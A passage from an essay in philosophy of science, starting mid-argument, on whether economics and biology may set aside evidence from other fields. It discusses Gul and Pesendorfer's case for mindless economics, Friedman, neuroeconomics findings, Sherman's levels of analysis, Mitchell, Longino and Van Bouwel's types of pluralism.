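Anti-realists can use the same error estimates as realists. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) describes two ways to understand effective theories. For someone who cares only about experimental results, there may be an endless series of these theories, each a tool for predicting what happens in a certain range of energies. Many realists think quantum field theory is accurate down to some real shortest distance, where it stops applying, perhaps because of quantum gravity. Both sides calculate the same corrections, and an instrumentalist has as much reason as a realist to learn where a theory will fail.

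To go further, the realist needs evidence that the things a theory describes exist within its limits. Fermi's theory has such evidence. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected antineutrinos from a nuclear reactor by the reactions the particles caused in a tank of water. We can believe that a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino without believing that the four particles meet at a point.

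The same applies to general relativity. Gravitational waves, which detectors first recorded in 2015, are good evidence that the geometry of spacetime changes over large distances much as Einstein's equation implies. They do not show whether spacetime is continuous at 10⁻³⁵ metres or made of something else. At that scale, we can use the mathematics of continuous spacetime as an instrumentalist would, as a calculating tool.

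## Can biology and economics set aside evidence from other fields?

Physicists can often calculate where a theory will stop being accurate, but economists and biologists usually can't, and some instead set a theory's limits by its subject matter. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economics is about choices, so facts about the brain cannot refute it. The biologist Paul Sherman argued that explaining how a behaviour works and explaining why it evolved are separate tasks, so the explanations do not compete.

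### The case for mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer wrote *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) against neuroeconomics, which uses brain scans and psychological evidence to test and improve economic theories. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economists want to know what people choose, and how their choices change with prices, incomes and other circumstances.
2. The content of an economic theory is therefore what it implies about choices, and two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
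3. Such a theory implies nothing about the brain.
4. So no discovery about the brain can contradict it.
5. If a discovery about the brain suggests a new theory, that theory may predict different choices, and then economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts the same choices, it adds nothing.
6. So evidence about the brain may inspire economic theories but cannot count for or against them.

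"The Case for Mindless Economics" says that once we know what a theory implies, "the non-choice evidence that motivated a novel theory becomes irrelevant" (quoted in Noah Smith, *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, Noahpinion, 2015).

Risk aversion shows what they had in mind. Suppose the utility of x pounds to someone is √x. An even chance of £100 or nothing then has an expected utility of

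½√100 + ½√0 = 5

which is also the utility of £25. This person would rather have £30 for certain than the gamble, although the gamble pays £50 on average. Economists call people risk averse if their utility rises more and more slowly in this way. Three neuroeconomists, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, had written instead that much risk-averse behaviour comes from fear, and that fear comes largely from the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. The reply in the slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, was that "risk aversion" means different things in the two disciplines, and that economic models "make no assumptions or draw no conclusions about the physiology of the brain". If someone took the £30 and a scan showed a calm amygdala, the formula would still be right.

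The same slides apply the second step to Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory that people compare what they get with a reference point and feel losses keenly. That would explain why someone who owns a mug is reluctant to part with it. According to a proposition in the slides, one version of the theory implies only one thing about choices, that people can compare any two options. It does not require someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. For Gul and Pesendorfer, the implication for choices is the theory's whole content, and the feeling of loss is only a suggestive story.

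The argument is right about theories that make no claims about the brain. On Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan likened refuting such theories with brain evidence to disproving a theorem about prime numbers with a study of cats. But he thought Gul and Pesendorfer went too far in separating economics from psychology. In his view, psychological evidence can refute an economic model, though evidence about nerve cells cannot.

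### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Half a century earlier, Milton Friedman had given economists a reason to ignore such evidence. Critics had pointed out that many businessmen, when asked, did not describe the calculations that firms supposedly use to maximise profits. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Friedman replied that asking them was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations for the balls' paths, although he has not. Friedman argued that firms similarly behave as if they had calculated the most profitable output, because those that do not tend to go out of business.

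Friedman concluded that we should judge a theory only by its predictions about "the class of phenomena which it is intended to 'explain'", which is domain restriction. His essay led Musgrave to distinguish three kinds of assumption.

Friedman and his successors defend theories in different ways. If a theory assumes that managers calculate, the businessmen's answers show that the assumption is false, but Friedman says this does not matter. Gul and Pesendorfer read all of economics in a second way, on which the theory is only that firms behave as if their managers calculated, and the answers do not contradict it. Economists who switch between the two readings can explain a price by what managers think and then, when someone questions the managers, deny that they were describing managers' thoughts.

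Friedman was an unusual instrumentalist. Ross (2012), in *Philosophy of economics*, points out that an instrumentalist about physics doubts whether particles such as bosons exist, whereas Friedman accepted that there are consumers, firms and prices and doubted only that economic theory describes them truly. Ross himself thinks these everyday words stand for abstractions when economists use them in a theory.

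Daniel Hausman answered Friedman in 1992 with the example of buying a used car. A good used car is one that runs reliably, but it doesn't follow that a buyer should rely on a test drive and refuse to look under the bonnet. A buyer who already knew how the car would run for the next ten years would have no need to inspect the engine. But the buyer has driven it for only twenty minutes, and a cracked engine block is evidence of how it will run later. Economists likewise want to predict future choices, and they have observed only some past ones.

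Hausman's comparison shows what is wrong with the fifth step of the mindless argument. Two theories may fit every choice people have made so far but predict different choices next year. Economists could wait for next year's choices, but they might learn now which theory to trust from evidence about how people make decisions.

### What brain scans have predicted

Camerer gives an example in *The case for mindful economics*. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and Camerer counts about a dozen theories that explain it. He and his colleagues used people's choices to estimate a number for the strength of the aversion. They also scanned the participants' brains and found that people with a weaker aversion had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area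 behind the eyes. They extended this trend to zero activity and predicted a value of 0.85 for patients with damage in that area. When such patients later made choices, the estimate was 0.82.

Gul and Pesendorfer could say that the patients' choices were the real test. But the scans had given economists reason to expect those choices, as evidence for a theory does. Still, a single close match in an unusual group of people is a modest success, and it provides little evidence about markets.

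Camerer also describes a game in which one player knows a fact and sends another player a message about it. Inexperienced players are more honest than the theory predicts, perhaps because they feel guilty about lying or because they find it hard to work out how much to lie. If they feel guilty, they should look at what the other player stands to lose. The experiment tracked players' eye movements to see which payoffs they looked at, and found that their pupils widened when they deceived, a sign of effort or arousal. Camerer and his colleagues tentatively concluded that players found it hard to work out how much to lie. He admits that a long series of experiments on choices alone might have separated the two explanations, but measuring pupils costs almost nothing.

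He also makes a simpler objection. If Gul and Pesendorfer define economics as the study of choices by means of choices, nobody can refute the definition, but it is not evidence that brain data are useless for predicting choices.

Harrison and Ross (2010), who are themselves sceptical of much brain-scan research, describe in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* when economists can ignore what goes on inside people's heads. In one imaginary population, people differ at random in how they weigh the present against the future, but markets penalise anyone who departs from a common rate of interest. In another, everyone's mind works the same way, and people change their plans as a reward gets closer. For example, they plan to wait until day 31 for £110 rather than take £100 on day 30, but when day 30 comes they take the £100.

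An economist can treat psychological differences as noise in the first population, but in the second those differences explain what people do. Harrison and Ross report that real populations fit neither extreme, and recommend including only as many psychological variables as the data require. So economists may sometimes set psychology aside, but only with evidence that markets make it irrelevant, much as the doctors needed to know about the vaccine before setting aside the trial on children.

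### Do economists make claims about minds?

Many economic explanations are not silent about psychology at all. Smith's example is the price of a share:

p = E[mx]

Here p is the price and x is what the share will pay. The factor m measures how much buyers will value an extra pound when the payment arrives, and E stands for the average over the outcomes they expect. Suppose for simplicity that m does not depend on the outcome. If m is 0.95 and buyers expect £100, the price is £95. It could fall to £76 because buyers have become more reluctant to bear risk:

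0.76 × £100 = £76

or because they have become gloomier about the payment:

0.95 × £80 = £76

We cannot tell from the price alone which has happened. Economists have debated for decades which kind of change explains the large swings in share prices. Some hold that attitudes to risk vary while expectations remain accurate. We can check this view by asking investors what returns they expect. In 2014 Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sets of survey data and found that investors expected the highest returns after prices had risen. If their expectations had been accurate, they would have expected low returns at those times.

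An economist could claim only that prices move as if attitudes to risk were changing. The surveys do not contradict this weaker claim, but unlike the original, it does not explain why prices move.

Dietrich and List argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) that economists make claims about people's minds, including their beliefs and preferences, even when they use only choices as evidence. Archaeologists similarly use pots as evidence for theories about the people who made them. Hausman makes a related point using the example of Romeo, who chooses to die although Juliet is alive. His choice does not show that he prefers death to life with her, because he believes she is dead. Economists cannot infer what people want from what they do without assuming something about what they believe.

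In a case that Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small apple, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by size fits both choices. Perhaps the guest follows a rule of politeness or wants the host's approval. These explanations may imply the same choices at this table but different behaviour elsewhere, and the guest could tell us which is right.

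Dietrich and List also offer a general argument for realism about mental states:

1. Our best economic theories attribute beliefs and preferences to people.
2. In any normal science, we should believe in whatever our best theories say exists, unless we have special reasons to doubt them.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should believe that the beliefs and preferences are real.

An anti-realist such as van Fraassen would reject the second premise for electrons, and so has no reason to accept it for preferences. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Dietrich and List take a preference to be whatever directs someone's actions, and someone who thinks of preferences as dispositions to choose could accept nearly all of that.

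Dietrich and List's more useful point is that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the mind with the brain. We can predict that a cat will come to the kitchen from its desire for food and its belief that there is some there, and a map of its nerve cells would not help. Like Fodor, Dietrich and List think such explanations do not reduce to physiology. They therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics need not become neuroscience, but they see no reason to exclude evidence about what people believe, and would also allow brain data where it helps to distinguish rival theories. According to Burkhard Schipper's *How mindless is standard economics really?*, economists already rely on evidence other than choices, because their theories have some content that no choice could reveal.

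### Sherman's levels of analysis

In "The Levels of Analysis" (1988), Sherman argued that biologists often quarrel because they are answering different questions. He built on the work of Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who had distinguished four things we might want to know about why an animal does something. Sherman and Kay Holekamp applied the scheme in 1989 to Belding's ground squirrels, whose young males leave home while their sisters stay:

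- **Mechanism.** Male hormones around the time of birth affect later behaviour. Females given testosterone soon after birth tended to leave home as males do.
- **Development.** Young males leave once they have grown heavy enough.
- **Function.** Males that leave avoid mating with their relatives.
- **Evolutionary history.** Males also leave home in related species, so the habit may be older than this one.

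All four answers can be true together. Showing that hormones make males leave would not refute the idea that leaving prevents inbreeding. Sherman concluded that hypotheses compete only with others at the same level.

This is good advice about what counts as a rival, but evidence from one level can still be relevant to another. For example, if young males regularly settled in burrows next to their mothers, that fact about how they move would cast doubt on the idea that moving prevents inbreeding.

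### Mitchell's social insects

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell calls Sherman's position isolationist. She agrees that different explanations can be compatible, but thinks biologists have to combine them to explain what happens in a particular case. Her main example is the division of labour in colonies of bees and ants. Young honeybees usually work inside the nest and older ones forage, although no bee gives orders. Biologists have proposed several ways this could come about:

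- **Different thresholds.** Bees differ genetically in how strong a stimulus has to be before they respond. Suppose the larvae get hungrier by one unit an hour, and feeding them brings their hunger back to zero. If one bee starts feeding at 3 and another at 7, the first always gets there before the second, which never feeds them at all. If we remove the first bee, the second takes over.
- **Learning.** A bee that succeeds at a task becomes more likely to do it again.
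- **Looking for work.** Bees hatch near the centre of the nest and take whatever jobs they find. As new bees hatch and take those jobs, the older ones move outwards.

Each model describes what would happen if only one cause were at work, so it implies nothing about the others. A biologist who uses the threshold model to explain a real colony also claims that thresholds account for most of what these bees do. Evidence about learning or the layout of the nest can refute that claim. The causes may also change one another, for example if practice lowers a bee's threshold. In that case, we couldn't work out their combined effect from evidence about each cause separately.

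Evidence about mechanisms can affect evolutionary explanations too. In 1999 Jennifer Fewell and Robert Page paired ant queens from a species whose queens normally start nests alone. In most pairs, one queen did most of the digging. Natural selection had not adapted these queens to share work, so some division of labour seems to arise without selection for it. Selection may still have refined it in large colonies. But a biologist can no longer argue that selection for specialised colonies must be the reason workers specialise, and cannot dismiss the experiment as concerning a different level.

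Mitchell gives no general method for combining explanations and expects the right combination to vary from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still need to work out what integration is and when it can succeed.

### Longino on human behaviour

Helen Longino doubts that researchers can always compare results from different fields. In *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), she examined several approaches to aggression and sexuality, including studies of twins, genes, brains and families, and found that they divide up the possible causes differently. For instance, a twin study counts conditions in the womb as part of the environment, but a sociologist may regard them as biological. The approaches therefore have no common list of causes for comparing their results.

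Twin studies show how this happens. Suppose that scores for aggression have a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. The simplest method divides the differences between people into three parts:

genes: 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4

environment the twins share: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

everything else: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

Suppose a study of families finds that harsh parenting makes children aggressive. This effect could fall in any of the three parts. If parents treat both twins harshly, it belongs to the shared environment, and if they are harsh to only one, it belongs to "everything else". If they are harsh because the children inherited a difficult temperament, the method counts the effect as genetic. So the claim that aggression is 40 per cent genetic does not contradict the family study.

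One objection is that this could protect weak research. Suppose the family study found only that harsh parents tend to have aggressive children. The parents also gave the children their genes, so the correlation might exist even if harshness had no effect. Studies of adopted children could test this, and the researchers should not be able to ignore those studies just because geneticists classify causes differently. The percentages may not be comparable, but evidence from both fields is relevant to whether harsh parenting makes children more aggressive.

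Research on depression is a real example. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with one version of a gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Many similar studies followed, most of them small. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied genes, using samples of up to 443,000 people, and found them no more closely linked to depression than genes chosen at random. They also found no good evidence that the genes' effects depended on stress or other circumstances. The earlier researchers had claimed that particular genes made a difference, so the larger study counted against that claim even though it used different methods.

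Longino's general account of science requires researchers to respond to criticism from people with different assumptions, so she does not recommend ignoring outsiders. Her finding that results are hard to compare is a reason to check whether a criticism applies, but not to dismiss it in advance.

### Which pluralists can ignore outside evidence?

Jeroen Van Bouwel distinguishes six positions on how explanations of the same thing are related. They differ in what they allow people to do with evidence from another approach:

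| Position | What should happen to the explanations | May researchers discount outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory reductionism | The most basic one should replace the rest | No, if it bears on the basic explanation |
| Temporary pluralism | They compete until one wins | No |
| Integrative pluralism | Researchers should combine them | No |
| Interactive pluralism | They may stay separate, but researchers should learn from one another | Only after considering it |
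| Isolationist pluralism | Each can develop without the others | Yes |
| Anything goes | All of them are acceptable | Yes |

Mitchell is an integrative pluralist, and Longino is closest to interactive pluralism. Sherman is an isolationist about levels. Gul and Pesendorfer do not present themselves as pluralists, but they treat economics and neuroscience as an isolationist would.

A theory can have no bearing on one finding from another field and contradict the next, so isolationists are wrong to decide which evidence to ignore by its field. For example, poor people in many countries get lung cancer more often than rich people. A social scientist might explain this by differences in how much people smoke, and a molecular biologist might explain how smoke damages DNA. Neither needs the other's evidence to make a good start. But the social scientist might instead claim that the difference comes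 from stress and has nothing to do with smoking. Tobacco smoke leaves a recognisable pattern of mutations in tumours, and that claim is wrong if most of the extra tumours among the poor have this pattern.
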